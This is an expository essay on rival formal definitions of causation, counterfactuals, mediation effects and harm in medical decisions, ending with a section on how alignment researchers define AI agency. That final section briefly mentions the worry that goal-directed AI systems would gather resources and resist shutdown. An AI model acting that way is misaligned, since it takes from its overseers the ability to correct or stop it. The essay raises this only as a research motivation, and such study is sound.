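One sign that the analysis was complete would be that new definitions agreed with the old ones, as they did for computability. Researchers are still choosing between versions and extending them to new subjects. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies the 2001, 2005 and 2015 definitions side by side to fault trees, the diagrams that engineers use to show how failures combine. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses a logic of actions instead of structural equations, and observes that almost all earlier definitions were for discrete domains, not for systems in which some quantities change continuously. If definitions for such systems agreed with the older ones wherever both apply, that would be much better evidence that the analysis was complete than another success with the Suzy and Billy example.

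A proof from agreed principles would settle more, as Dershowitz and Gurevich's proof does for anyone who accepts their postulates, but such principles are hard to find for causation. Hall's five principles all seem true of it, yet no single relation satisfies all five, so any consistent list would have to leave out something that many people believe. Halpern would ideally have proved that some version of the definition was the right one, but he knows of "no way to argue convincingly" for such a claim and settles for showing that the definition is useful.

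A definition could meet the standard of usefulness if someone says what it is meant to be useful for. On Carnap's view, an explication needs nothing more. Beckers's 2025 definition comes closest to meeting this standard, because its stated purpose is to help people learn a causal model, and one could test whether it does so better than its rivals. An analysis could then be complete for one purpose and not for another. An engineer who wants to prevent fires might need no definition beyond the equations, while a court would still have to decide whether the arsonist caused a particular fire.

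## First point of dispute: assumptions that no experiment can test

People who use different formalisms can agree that the drug's average effect is 0.20 and still disagree about the usual assumption in structural causal models that the background factors are statistically independent, known as independent errors. Wang and colleagues observe that statisticians new to causal models often find this assumption mild because it resembles a routine one in ordinary statistics. Many of these statisticians consider the assumption of no unmeasured confounding extremely strong, although the assumption of independent errors is much stronger.

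### Counting the assumptions

Wang and colleagues show how much stronger by counting the numbers needed to specify a model with three yes-or-no variables, like those in the drug trial. Seven facts describe each patient:

- L, the patient's actual severity
- A(1) and A(0), whether the patient would take the drug if severely ill and if mildly ill
- Y(1,1), Y(1,0), Y(0,1) and Y(0,0), whether the patient would recover at each combination of severity and treatment

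Seven yes-or-no facts about each patient give 2⁷ = 128 possible kinds of patient. The shares of these kinds must add up to 1, so 127 of them determine the model. Each assumption reduces how many of the shares can vary freely.

| Assumption | What it requires | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 127 |
| No unmeasured confounding | Y(a) ⫫ A \| L, for a = 0 and a = 1 | 123 |
| Strong ignorability | (Y(1), Y(0)) ⫫ A \| L | 121 |
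| Independent errors | L, the pair of A(l) and the four Y(l,a) are mutually independent | 19 |

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding imposes one equation for each combination of severity and treatment, or four in all. Strong ignorability, the version of this assumption that Dawid's approach cannot express, concerns the four possible combinations of Y(1) and Y(0), so it imposes three equations at each severity, or six in all.

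Under independent errors, 19 numbers are enough: one for the share of severe cases, three for the shares of the four possible pairs of A(1) and A(0), and 15 for the shares of the 16 recovery types. The share of any combination of these is the product of their separate shares. No unmeasured confounding requires 104 more numbers, so independent errors adds 104 constraints, and the average effect does not depend on any of them.

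Most of the assumptions implied by independent errors are cross-world, which means they relate potential outcomes that can never occur together. One implies that whether a patient would take the drug if severely ill is independent of whether the same patient would recover if mildly ill. The single-world intervention graphs that match Dawid's system avoid such assumptions and require only that L, A(l) and Y(l,a) be mutually independent for each severity l and treatment a. This takes 14 equations, one for each of the ten pairs that can occur together and one for each of the four triples, and leaves 113 free numbers. These equations are enough to predict the effect of any intervention on severity or treatment. Assuming independent errors adds another 94 equations, all of them cross-world. Richardson and Robins note that the number of unnecessary assumptions grows faster than exponentially with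 the number of variables.

### The natural direct effect

The extra assumptions make a difference when researchers ask how a treatment works. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider a trial that assigns smokers at random either to stop or to carry on. Let A be 1 for those who carry on, M be 1 for those with high blood pressure a month later, and Y be 1 for those who have a heart attack within three months. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment may affect the outcome. Suppose that everyone follows instructions and the trial gives these invented, exaggerated results:

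| | Stopped smoking | Carried on smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Heart attack rate, normal blood pressure | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heart attack rate, high blood pressure | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overall heart attack rate is 0.10 among those who stopped smoking and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26 among those who carried on, so smoking raises the risk by 0.16. How much of this increase does not go through blood pressure?

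The controlled direct effect compares smoking with stopping if everyone were given the same blood pressure. It is 0 at normal blood pressure and 0.20 at high blood pressure, assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and heart attacks within either group. A trial that assigned both smoking and blood pressure at random could check both figures.

The natural direct effect instead keeps each person's blood pressure at whatever it would have been without smoking:

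NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)].

Here E means the average, M(0) is a person's blood pressure without smoking, and Y(1, M(0)) is whether that person would have a heart attack if they smoked but their blood pressure stayed at M(0). In 2001 Pearl gave a way to calculate the average of Y(1, M(0)) from ordinary data, known as the mediation formula:

P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = Σₘ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0).

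We take the smokers' heart attack rate at each level of blood pressure and weight it by how common that level is among those who stopped. The result is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20. Subtracting 0.10, the rate without smoking, gives a natural direct effect of 0.10.

The derivation begins by dividing people according to their blood pressure without smoking:

P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = Σₘ P(Y(1,m) = 1 | M(0) = m) × P(M(0) = m).

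This follows from the rules of probability. The next step is to drop the condition M(0) = m from the first factor, which requires

M(0) ⫫ Y(1,m), for m = 0 and m = 1.

Then we replace P(Y(1,m) = 1) with the heart attack rate among smokers whose blood pressure is m, and P(M(0) = m) with the share of those who stopped whose blood pressure is m. Both replacements need only single-world assumptions. But M(0) ⫫ Y(1,m) is a cross-world assumption, because it relates a person's blood pressure without smoking to the same person's heart attacks with smoking. It follows from independent errors, but not from a single-world graph.

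### Two models that fit every trial

Robins and Richardson describe a biological mechanism that would violate the cross-world assumption. In a simplified version, half the population produces a substance that protects against high blood pressure by binding to a receptor in the neck. Without smoking, people who produce it have normal blood pressure and everyone else has high blood pressure. In smokers, nicotine blocks the receptor, so the substance no longer affects blood pressure. But other chemicals in the smoke make the heart's arteries sensitive to the substance. Smokers who have both the substance and high blood pressure have a heart attack risk of 0.5, and everyone else has a risk of 0.1.

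This fits the whole table. Half the smokers with high blood pressure have the substance, so their average risk is (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. But suppose everyone smoked and kept the blood pressure they would have had without smoking. Nobody with the substance would then have high blood pressure, so everyone's risk would be 0.1. The natural direct effect is therefore 0, not 0.10.

In a model with independent errors that fits the same table, the smokers' risk at high blood pressure is 0.3 whatever their blood pressure would have been without smoking, and the natural direct effect is 0.10. Randomising both smoking and blood pressure would not help us choose between the models, because they predict the same heart attack rate for every combination. To check the cross-world assumption directly, we would have to observe someone's blood pressure without smoking, return them to their original state, and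 then observe them as a smoker. This is usually impossible, particularly when the outcome is death. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) therefore calls the assumption "fundamentally metaphysical".

Without the cross-world assumption, the data still limit the natural direct effect to a range. Robins and Richardson's bounds put it between −0.10 and 0.30 here, so we cannot tell whether it is harmful. The bounds would be much narrower, from −0.02 to 0.02, if only 2 per cent of those who stopped had high blood pressure and the heart attack rates were the same.

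Another option is to change the question by giving smokers blood pressures at random, in the proportions found among those who stopped, instead of keeping each smoker at their own M(0). Half of those with the substance and half of those without it would then have high blood pressure, and the heart attack rate would be 0.20 in both models. Vanessa Didelez and colleagues proposed such an effect in 2006. Trials can test it and the mediation formula gives the right answer, but Robins and Richardson object to calling it the natural direct effect, because it is a different quantity.

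### Pearl's defence

Richardson and Robins argue that assuming independent errors "severs the connection between experimentation and causal inference". The assumption of no unmeasured confounding can't be tested from observational records either. But a randomised trial could show that a conclusion based on it was wrong, whereas no trial on smoking and blood pressure could show that the figure of 0.10 was wrong.

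Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, accepts that the assumptions are untestable but calls them "conceptually meaningful" and not very different from the usual no-confounding assumptions. He presumes that investigators know enough science to judge them. His running example is a programme that encourages students to do more homework. If intelligence affects both how long students study and how well they do in the exam, the errors for homework and exam scores are dependent. A teacher can judge whether this is likely without thinking about two possible worlds.

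He also argues that researchers need natural effects when a policy would disable a mechanism rather than set a variable to a chosen value. Suppose a government wants to reduce the gender gap in hiring and has two expensive options, making hiring decisions gender-blind or reducing gender inequality in education. Gender-blind hiring would remove the direct effect of gender but leave applicants' qualifications as they were. The controlled direct effect is defined with all applicants' qualifications set to the same level, so it would not tell the government how much gender-blind hiring would reduce the gap.

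Pearl could reply that the hidden substance in the example is a common cause of blood pressure and heart attacks. It appears in both equations, so anyone who knew the biology would not have assumed independent errors. That is right, but the assumption still requires more knowledge than the usual ones. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) calls such a factor a "cross-world confounder" because it violates the cross-world assumption without confounding any of the ordinary effects. Someone could correctly judge that nothing confounds blood pressure and heart attacks among smokers or among non-smokers, and still get the natural direct effect wrong. The paper concludes that the cross-world assumption needs its own justification.

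In *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations* (2010), Richardson, Robins and Pearl debated how much researchers can be expected to know. Richardson wrote that he and Robins object only to untestable assumptions that produce definite answers, not to reasoning with counterfactuals. He knew of few cases in epidemiology or the social sciences where anyone knows enough to vouch for such assumptions. He thought that in most observational studies it is already very hard to recover what a randomised experiment would have found.

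### Nicotine-free cigarettes

The natural direct effect can become testable if we add variables. Robins and Richardson discuss a story, similar to Pearl's own examples, about a company that can remove the nicotine from cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other chemicals in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. A person who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the same blood pressure as if they had not smoked, but all the other effects of smoking, so their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)).

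The two models now make different predictions. If everyone in a trial smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, the heart attack rate would be 0.20 under independent errors and 0.10 with the hidden substance. Whether the cross-world assumption can be tested therefore depends on which variables the model includes. Robins and Richardson also show that someone who rejects cross-world assumptions can derive the mediation formula from the story by treating nicotine and the other chemicals as separate variables. The derivation requires that no unmeasured factor affect both blood pressure and heart attacks, even in people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. The hidden substance violates this condition because it would affect both in those people.

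For other mechanisms, it is hard to describe a suitable experiment. In another of their stories, nicotine raises blood pressure through receptors in the neck and damages arteries through the same kind of receptor in the heart, and the body also produces some nicotine naturally. To measure the natural direct effect, we would have to stop nicotine from cigarettes reaching the neck while letting the body's own nicotine through. A tiny cage around the cells in the neck would block nicotine from both sources, unless chemists could modify the nicotine in cigarettes so that the cage blocked only that. Some people would say the effect therefore has no clear meaning, and others would say we need more imagination in designing experiments.

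Robins and Richardson do not try to settle that disagreement, and they admit that the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than strict critics suggest, because many experiments would be unethical and people in trials may differ from the wider population. But the cigarette story suggests a reasonable way to use the mediation formula. If someone can describe the product or policy that the figure of 0.10 refers to, it is a forecast that a later trial could refute. Otherwise, it is safer to report the bounds.

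### What structural models can leave out

A structural causal model does not have to assume independent errors. Wang and colleagues note that people use the term for models with and without this assumption, and that Pearl's textbook defines it both ways. Pearl's 2014 paper also includes diagrams of models with dependent errors. Users of potential outcomes can write M(0) ⫫ Y(1,m) whenever they believe it. In an interview on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl says more generally that an assumption in either framework can be written as an assumption in the other.

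In the example, the structural model with independent errors imposes 104 more constraints than potential outcomes with no unmeasured confounding, so the two are not notational variants. But anyone can add the same constraints to potential outcomes, or leave them out of a structural model. The dispute therefore does not show that structural models can express something potential outcomes cannot.

The notation still affects which assumptions people make. Pearl says in the interview that logically equivalent frameworks can differ in how transparent and manageable they are, just as the equation of a straight line is much harder to work with in polar coordinates than in Cartesian ones. By the same reasoning, a notation can make a strong assumption too easy to adopt. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) argues that representing causal graphs as structural equations has helped to hide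 cross-world assumptions from the people who rely on them. In potential-outcome notation, a researcher has to write out M(0) ⫫ Y(1,m), where the 0 and the 1 show that the assumption relates two different worlds. In a structural model, the same assumption follows from leaving out a two-headed arrow between M and Y.

Adding that arrow would usually concede too much, because it allows any dependence between the errors, including ordinary confounding among smokers. We could then no longer calculate even the controlled direct effects from the table. Robins and Richardson take an intermediate position, accepting the single-world independences and leaving the cross-world ones open. Richardson pointed out in the 2010 exchange that structural equations can also represent this position, with a particular pattern of dependence among the errors. But a researcher has to specify that pattern deliberately,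 whereas the usual diagrams allow only an arrow or no arrow.

Dawid's approach differs because it cannot express M(0) ⫫ Y(1,m). Robins and Richardson suggest that someone who rejects counterfactuals could instead define the natural direct effect of smoking as the difference in heart attack risk between smoking nicotine-free cigarettes and not smoking. That definition compares only two actions, but it cannot be used until someone has described the cigarettes.

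## Second point of dispute: whether causal reasoning needs counterfactuals

The dispute about independent errors was over how much to assume about potential outcomes that can never occur together. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) goes further and argues that predicting the effects of an action does not require such pairs of outcomes. He objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test the assumptions researchers make about one, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

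As in the aspirin example, a decision requires only a probability distribution over the outcomes of each action. Dawid calls these distributions hypothetical rather than counterfactual because they don't contradict any known fact. Before a patient decides about the drug, they could still either take it or not. On this usage, the recovery rates of 0.75 and 0.55 in the drug trial are hypothetical, although many researchers would call them counterfactual.

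Dawid also objects that if a patient has both values, Y(1) and Y(0), before treatment, something must already settle how the patient would respond to each option. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think this makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the whole future, as Pierre-Simon Laplace believed. Even then, it is hard to allow for a doctor who chooses freely, or for what happens to the patient after treatment. Nobody has the information that Laplace's predictions would need, so our forecasts have to be probabilistic whether or not he was right.

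### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Dawid's claim is about what he calls the effects of causes, meaning what an action is likely to bring about. He contrasts this with the causes of effects, meaning whether an earlier action caused something that has already happened. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that the effects of causes are usually "far more accessible to our study".

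Dawid and Musio explain why with four questions about Juanita, a 55-year-old woman from one of the test cases in the Lipitor lawsuit.

- **Forecasting:** Juanita has started taking Lipitor. Is she likely to develop diabetes?
- **Backcasting:** Juanita has diabetes. Did she take Lipitor?
- **Decision:** Juanita is considering Lipitor. Should she take it?
- **Attribution:** Juanita took Lipitor and developed diabetes. Was that because of the Lipitor?

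In each of the first three questions, we are unsure about an event and could work out its probability from good data on similar people. In the fourth, we know that both events happened and are unsure only how they are related. Bayes' theorem doesn't help here, although Laplace introduced it as a way to find the probabilities of causes. We can use it to calculate the probability that a diabetic woman took Lipitor, but she could have taken it and developed diabetes for some other reason.

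This is why Dawid and Musio allow counterfactuals for attribution, though they think the answers will be partly arbitrary. Extra information can reduce the arbitrariness but usually can't remove it.

### How many patients does the drug save?

The drug trial data do not determine b, the share of patients who would recover if and only if they took the drug. Since 75 per cent would recover with the drug and 55 per cent without it, b determines the shares who would recover either way, only without the drug, and in neither case.

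| | Would recover without the drug | Would not recover without the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with the drug | 0.75 − b | b | 0.75 |
| Would not recover with the drug | b − 0.20 | 0.45 − b | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so b lies between 0.20 and 0.45. The share of patients whose recovery the drug would prevent is b − 0.20, which lies between 0 and 0.25. Separating the severe cases from the mild ones does not narrow either range.

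To get a single number we have to add an assumption. If the drug never prevents a recovery, b is 0.20. Alternatively, suppose that severity is the only background factor that affects recovery, and that a patient's two responses are independent given severity. A severe patient then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of recovering with the drug but not without it, and a mild patient has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Half the patients are severe cases, so

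b = 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.315.

| Assumption | Saved by the drug | Harmed by the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The drug never prevents a recovery | 0.20 | 0 |
| Independent responses, given severity | 0.315 | 0.115 |
| As much harm as the data allow | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The first and last rows match the two sets of structural equations that fitted the trial equally well. All three rows predict the same result for every experiment that gives or withholds the drug.

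### Should that share guide treatment?

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that patients should care what share of people a treatment helps and what share it harms. They imagine a trial in which the death rate is 10 per cent both for patients who get the drug and for those who don't. The drug might have no effect on survival, or it might save 10 per cent of patients and kill another 10 per cent. If it also relieved pain, they think everyone would consider it safe in the first case, but people who could bear the pain would avoid it in the second.

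On Dawid's view, nobody should treat the two drugs differently. A patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying whether they take the second drug or refuse it. The difference between the drugs matters only to someone who minds dying from the drug more than dying from the disease, or who can find out which patients the drug would kill.

Mueller and Pearl's main example shows how one might find out. In a randomised trial, 49 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it, and the rates are the same for men and women. A survey then records what happens when people choose for themselves. For every 100 men:

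- 70 choose the drug, and 49 of them survive.
- 30 avoid it, and 21 of them survive.

According to the trial, 49 of the 100 men would survive if all of them took the drug, and 21 would survive if none did. The 70 men who choose the drug account for all 49, so none of the 30 who avoid it would survive with it. But 21 of those 30 survive without it, so the drug would kill them. These 21 are also all the men who would survive if nobody took the drug, so the 49 survivors who chose it would have died without it. Of the 70 women in 100 who choose the drug, about 19 survive, against 21 of the 30 who avoid it. The same reasoning shows that the drug would save 28 women in 100 and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, but that a man has reason to worry.

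Dawid and Senn object to a rule that might follow from this, under which doctors treat a group only if the drug saves more than three times as many people as it kills. Doctors would then withhold the drug from men, because it saves 49 in 100 and kills 21, and 49 is less than 3 × 21. As a result, 21 men in 100 would survive instead of 49. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

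They would instead use the survey to ask each man whether he would choose the drug. If only those who say yes took it, 70 men in 100 would survive. Calculating this requires only the survival rates with and without the drug in each group. Mueller and Pearl reach the same figure of 70 by imagining a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. So both sides would use information about individual patients if they had it, but they disagree about what to do without it.

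*Quantifying Harm* (2022) expresses the two positions as a single rule with different values of a number λ, called harm aversion:

treat if and only if (share saved) > (1 + λ) × (share harmed).

The average effect is the share saved minus the share harmed, so this means treating when the average effect exceeds λ times the share harmed. Dawid and Senn hold that λ should be 0. In our drug trial, a doctor with λ = 2 would treat only if the drug harmed fewer than 10 per cent of patients. The doctor would use it if it never prevents a recovery, but not if it harms 11.5 or 25 per cent of patients. The survey method does not help, because the recovery rates under the doctors' own choices still leave b anywhere from 0.20 to 0.45.

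The rule can still give an answer when the share harmed is uncertain. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, point to an example that Dawid and Senn use to show how little we can learn from the data. The average effect is 0.28 and the share harmed is between 0 and 0.12. Under the rule, a doctor with λ = 2 should treat if the share harmed is below 0.14, so this doctor should treat even if the share is 0.12.

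When the data prove that a treatment harms people, ordinary averages also show it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) prove in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the two kinds of analysis always agree about whether there is harm. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the men who avoid the drug have a survival rate of 70 per cent without it and zero with it, so the harm is clear without considering pairs of outcomes. In our trial the average effect is 0.20 both among patients who took the drug and among those who did not, so neither analysis detects harm. The remaining dispute is about harm that the data allow but do not prove.

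Dawid and Senn also doubt that anyone should combine a trial with a survey in this way, since the method requires the same kinds of people in both. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, two groups of centres followed nearly identical protocols, yet their patients differed at the start, and results differed between the groups even for patients taking the same drug. Surveys and trials usually have much less in common than these two groups did. This is a good reason to distrust figures as exact as 49 and 21, but it doesn't show that the question is meaningless.

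### Preferences about what would have happened

Some critics think harm aversion is incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil asked in 2025 which of two guns to choose for a game of Russian roulette, when one kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose we give half as much credit for a life saved by choosing the safer gun as for one saved by choosing the more dangerous gun. If the two outcomes are independent, the safer gun saves someone the other would kill with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, and the more dangerous gun saves someone the safer one would kill with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Half of 1/7 is 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so we should pick the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

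In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that the same numbers can make sense in another setting. Suppose that setting cash bail would prevent a new arrest for 1/7 of defendants but cause one for another 5/42, who would not otherwise have been arrested again. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes than to the arrests it prevents, and release everyone without bail.

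Koch and colleagues also answer the charge that harm-averse preferences are incoherent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One condition, transitivity, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Harm-averse preferences can violate such conditions if we describe results only by what actually happened. Koch and colleagues describe results by the decision and all the potential outcomes, so a patient who died but would have lived without treatment counts as a different case from one who would have died anyway. They prove that harm-averse preferences then satisfy the conditions.

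The proof does not settle what a harm-averse doctor should do in our trial. Koch and colleagues distinguish additive utilities, which are sums of separate values for each potential outcome. The expected value of such a utility depends only on the recovery rates of 0.75 and 0.55. Harm aversion is not additive, because its extra penalty applies only to patients who would recover without the drug but not with it. Koch and Imai showed in an earlier paper that additive utilities are the largest class whose expected values data can determine. The doctor's preferences are therefore consistent, but the trial can't always show which treatment they favour. The axioms should not persuade Dawid either, because they assume that each patient has a pair of outcomes to care about.

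### Separating counterfactuals from interventions

Pearl describes causal reasoning as a ladder with three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. In his view, counterfactuals are on the top rung, and reasoning about them requires the ability to reason about interventions. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Junhyung Park, Fanny Yang and Thomas Icard argue that interventions and counterfactuals are independent additions to ordinary probability.

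A causal space represents interventions by combining a probability distribution over several variables, such as severity, treatment and recovery, with a rule for each subset of them. The rule gives the distribution over all the variables if someone sets that subset to chosen values. These rules must satisfy two axioms. Setting no variables leaves the original distribution unchanged, and any variable that someone sets has the value they chose. The definition doesn't involve comparing a patient with the same patient in another world, which supports Dawid's claim that one can reason about interventions without counterfactuals.

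A counterfactual probability space has several worlds but no interventions. Each outcome specifies what happens in every world, and one probability distribution covers all the outcomes. Suppose a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, which involves an intervention, or if they had attended without being forced, which does not. The answers may differ because students who choose to attend may also have worked harder at home. We can answer either question using a counterfactual causal space, which has both several worlds and interventions.

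The distribution also determines how much the worlds have in common. At one extreme they are independent, and at the other, whatever happens in one happens in all. For the drug trial we can use two worlds, one where everyone takes the drug and one where nobody does. If each patient has the same severity in both worlds and the worlds are otherwise independent, the share of patients saved is 0.315. If the worlds are completely independent, it is 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.3375. Other distributions give 0.20 or 0.45.

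Park and his co-authors show how to construct a counterfactual space from any structural causal model or set of potential outcomes, so their framework generalises both. It can represent every value of b between 0.20 and 0.45, but choosing one requires a reason from outside the framework.

### Counterfactuals in a world of chance

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) offers such a reason as a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. Pearl handles chance by adding a response variable that lists how each patient would react to each treatment, like the four types of patient in the earlier translation. He assumes that such variables can always stand for something real, which Dawid and Beckers deny.

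Beckers's argument holds even if the world is deterministic. Suppose the most detailed possible description of a system has one background factor, with values 1, 2 and 3, and an outcome that always equals it. A coarser description records only whether the factor is 1. When it is not, the outcome may be 2 or 3, so at this level the outcome is a matter of chance. Adding a second background variable that decides between 2 and 3 would restore determinism, but it would contradict the assumption that the original description was the most detailed one. Beckers requires every combination of background variables' values to be possible, so the second variable would also have to vary when the factor is 1, and the value 1 would then cover several distinct states.

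Beckers acknowledges that one could resist this by denying that any description is the most detailed. One could also allow a variable that exists only when the factor is not 1. But it would be odd if the meaning of every counterfactual depended on either view.

Unlike Dawid, Beckers keeps counterfactuals. The proposal applies to what Beckers calls causally complete models, which contain only real variables and leave out no cause of any outcome. In these models, an outcome stays as it was if none of its causes would have been different. If any of them would have been different, the outcome's probability depends only on the new values of the causes, not on what actually happened. Formally, Beckers treats the potential outcomes for different values of the causes as independent.

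Ana was severely ill, took the drug and recovered. Without the drug, a severely ill patient recovers with probability 0.4, so the probability that Ana needed the drug is 0.6. The trial alone showed only that this probability was between one third and one. Beckers's definition also gives 0.315 as the share of all patients the drug saves, provided that severity and treatment are the only causes of recovery.

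That proviso is unlikely to hold for real patients, since their age and immune systems also matter. Watson and Beckers prove that if there may be an unobserved background factor, the new approach allows exactly the same range of answers as Pearl's. Beckers thinks the definition will be most useful for systems people have built, such as computer programs, where we can list all the causes.

Watson and Beckers narrow the range by assuming that, whatever the background factors, treatment never lowers the chance of recovery. This is weaker than assuming that treatment never prevents a recovery. They add invented survey data to a trial with recovery rates of 49 and 21 per cent, and the assumption lowers the maximum share harmed from 16 per cent to under 12 per cent. A doctor with λ = 2 can then treat, since the maximum is below the required 14 per cent.

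But "harm" has a strange meaning in the model that gives 0.315. The drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 0.20, so no patient has reason to fear it, yet it counts as harming 11.5 per cent of them because a patient's luck with the drug is independent of their luck without it. Watson and Beckers recognise the problem and suggest a lower value of λ for such models, whereas Dawid would set λ to 0.

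### Do the new definitions show confluence?

Beckers proves that this definition is equivalent to two others. Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern proposed one in 2024, assuming that an equation's results for different values of the causes are independent. The other is Beckers's earlier definition, which updates a model after each outcome by giving that outcome probability 1 under its actual causes and changing nothing else.

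The equivalence with Galhotra and Halpern's definition covers every counterfactual, while the one with Beckers's own earlier definition has exceptions, though it covers simple counterfactuals and quantities like 0.315. For example, suppose a severely ill patient did not take the drug and did not recover. The new definition gives a probability of 0 that this patient would both have recovered and not have recovered with the drug, as one would expect. The earlier definition gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because it treats the two halves as separate statements about chances and multiplies the chances.

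This is much weaker evidence than the agreement among definitions of computability. Two of the three definitions have the same author, who has also worked with Halpern on defining harm. More importantly, all three treat a patient's responses to different treatments as independent, so the proofs mainly show that one assumption can be formulated in several ways. Church's and Turing's definitions shared no such obvious assumption. Pearl's approach, which does not require independence, still allows any value from 0.20 to 0.45.

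The assumption has wider support. Dawid suggested it in 2000 for models that include every relevant cause, and Robins and Sander Greenland proposed a version of it in a reply defending counterfactuals against him. People on both sides found the idea natural, which counts in its favour, but Beckers does not take their agreement as proof that the definition is correct.

There is also a case that should make us suspicious of it. Suppose a pill raises everyone's chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.51, and nothing else affects recovery. All three definitions imply that the pill saves 0.51 × 0.50 = 25.5 per cent of patients and harms 0.49 × 0.50 = 24.5 per cent. If the pill had no effect, we would remove its arrow from the graph, and both shares would fall to zero. It is hard to believe that such a tiny change in a pill's effect could make so much difference to how many people it saves and harms.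 If this is an error, comparing the three definitions could not have revealed it, because all three contain it.

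## Rival definitions of agency

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, also relies on concepts with rival formal definitions, and agency is one of the most basic. Researchers worry about systems that pursue goals, because gathering resources and resisting shutdown would help with almost any goal. They therefore want to know which systems have goals, but the field has no widely accepted definition of an agent, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes.

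They also want to know which part of a system has the goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program with two parts. An actor chooses the action that a critic rates highest, and the critic is trained to predict the reward each action will bring. If we treat only the critic as an agent, we will conclude that the program is not trying to influence the reward, because the critic aims only to predict accurately. But the two parts together do steer towards high rewards.

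A thermostat set to 20 degrees is a good test case for four of the definitions. Suppose that each minute the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The room warms while the heater is on and cools while it is off.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we can predict what an object will do either from its physical workings or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its actions. They describe it as an agent by giving a goal and assuming that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Since many rules and goals are possible, they give each one a prior weight. Let M_d be the weighted average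 of the probabilities that the rules assign to the observed actions, and M_g the same average for the goals. If the system is equally likely beforehand to be an agent or a device, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons, and each possible rule was a reaction to the triangle's last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the goals than under the rules. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. It classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device. It also gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random was a device, although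 neither kind of description predicted its moves well.

The thermostat is on what Orseau and colleagues call the "knife edge". The rule "if the room is below 20 degrees, heat it" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" predict the same actions, so however long we watch, the probability that the thermostat is an agent depends only on the prior weights. One option they discuss is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit in its length. If the rule and the goal are equally long, the thermostat is an agent with probability 1/2. If the rule is three bits longer, the probability is 8/9. The lengths depend on the language used to write the descriptions, and they accept that the probability is subjective.

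### Adapting to a changed world

Kenton and colleagues object that this method looks only at what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent that wants to stop the water. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

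The formal definition starts with a structural causal model and adds a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, specifying how that variable depends on its causes. Agents are an exception to the usual assumption that each equation can change without changing the others, because changing how the world responds to an agent's actions also changes the equation for what the agent does.

In one example, a mouse chooses whether to go left or right on a patch of ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If experimenters reduce the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. The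 causal graph represents this response with an arrow from the mechanism for getting the cheese to the mechanism for the mouse's choice.

Two further experiments identify the decision and the goal. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, so the choice is a decision. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. Getting the cheese is the goal, because the mouse would still respond to changes in the cheese even if eating it had no further effects.

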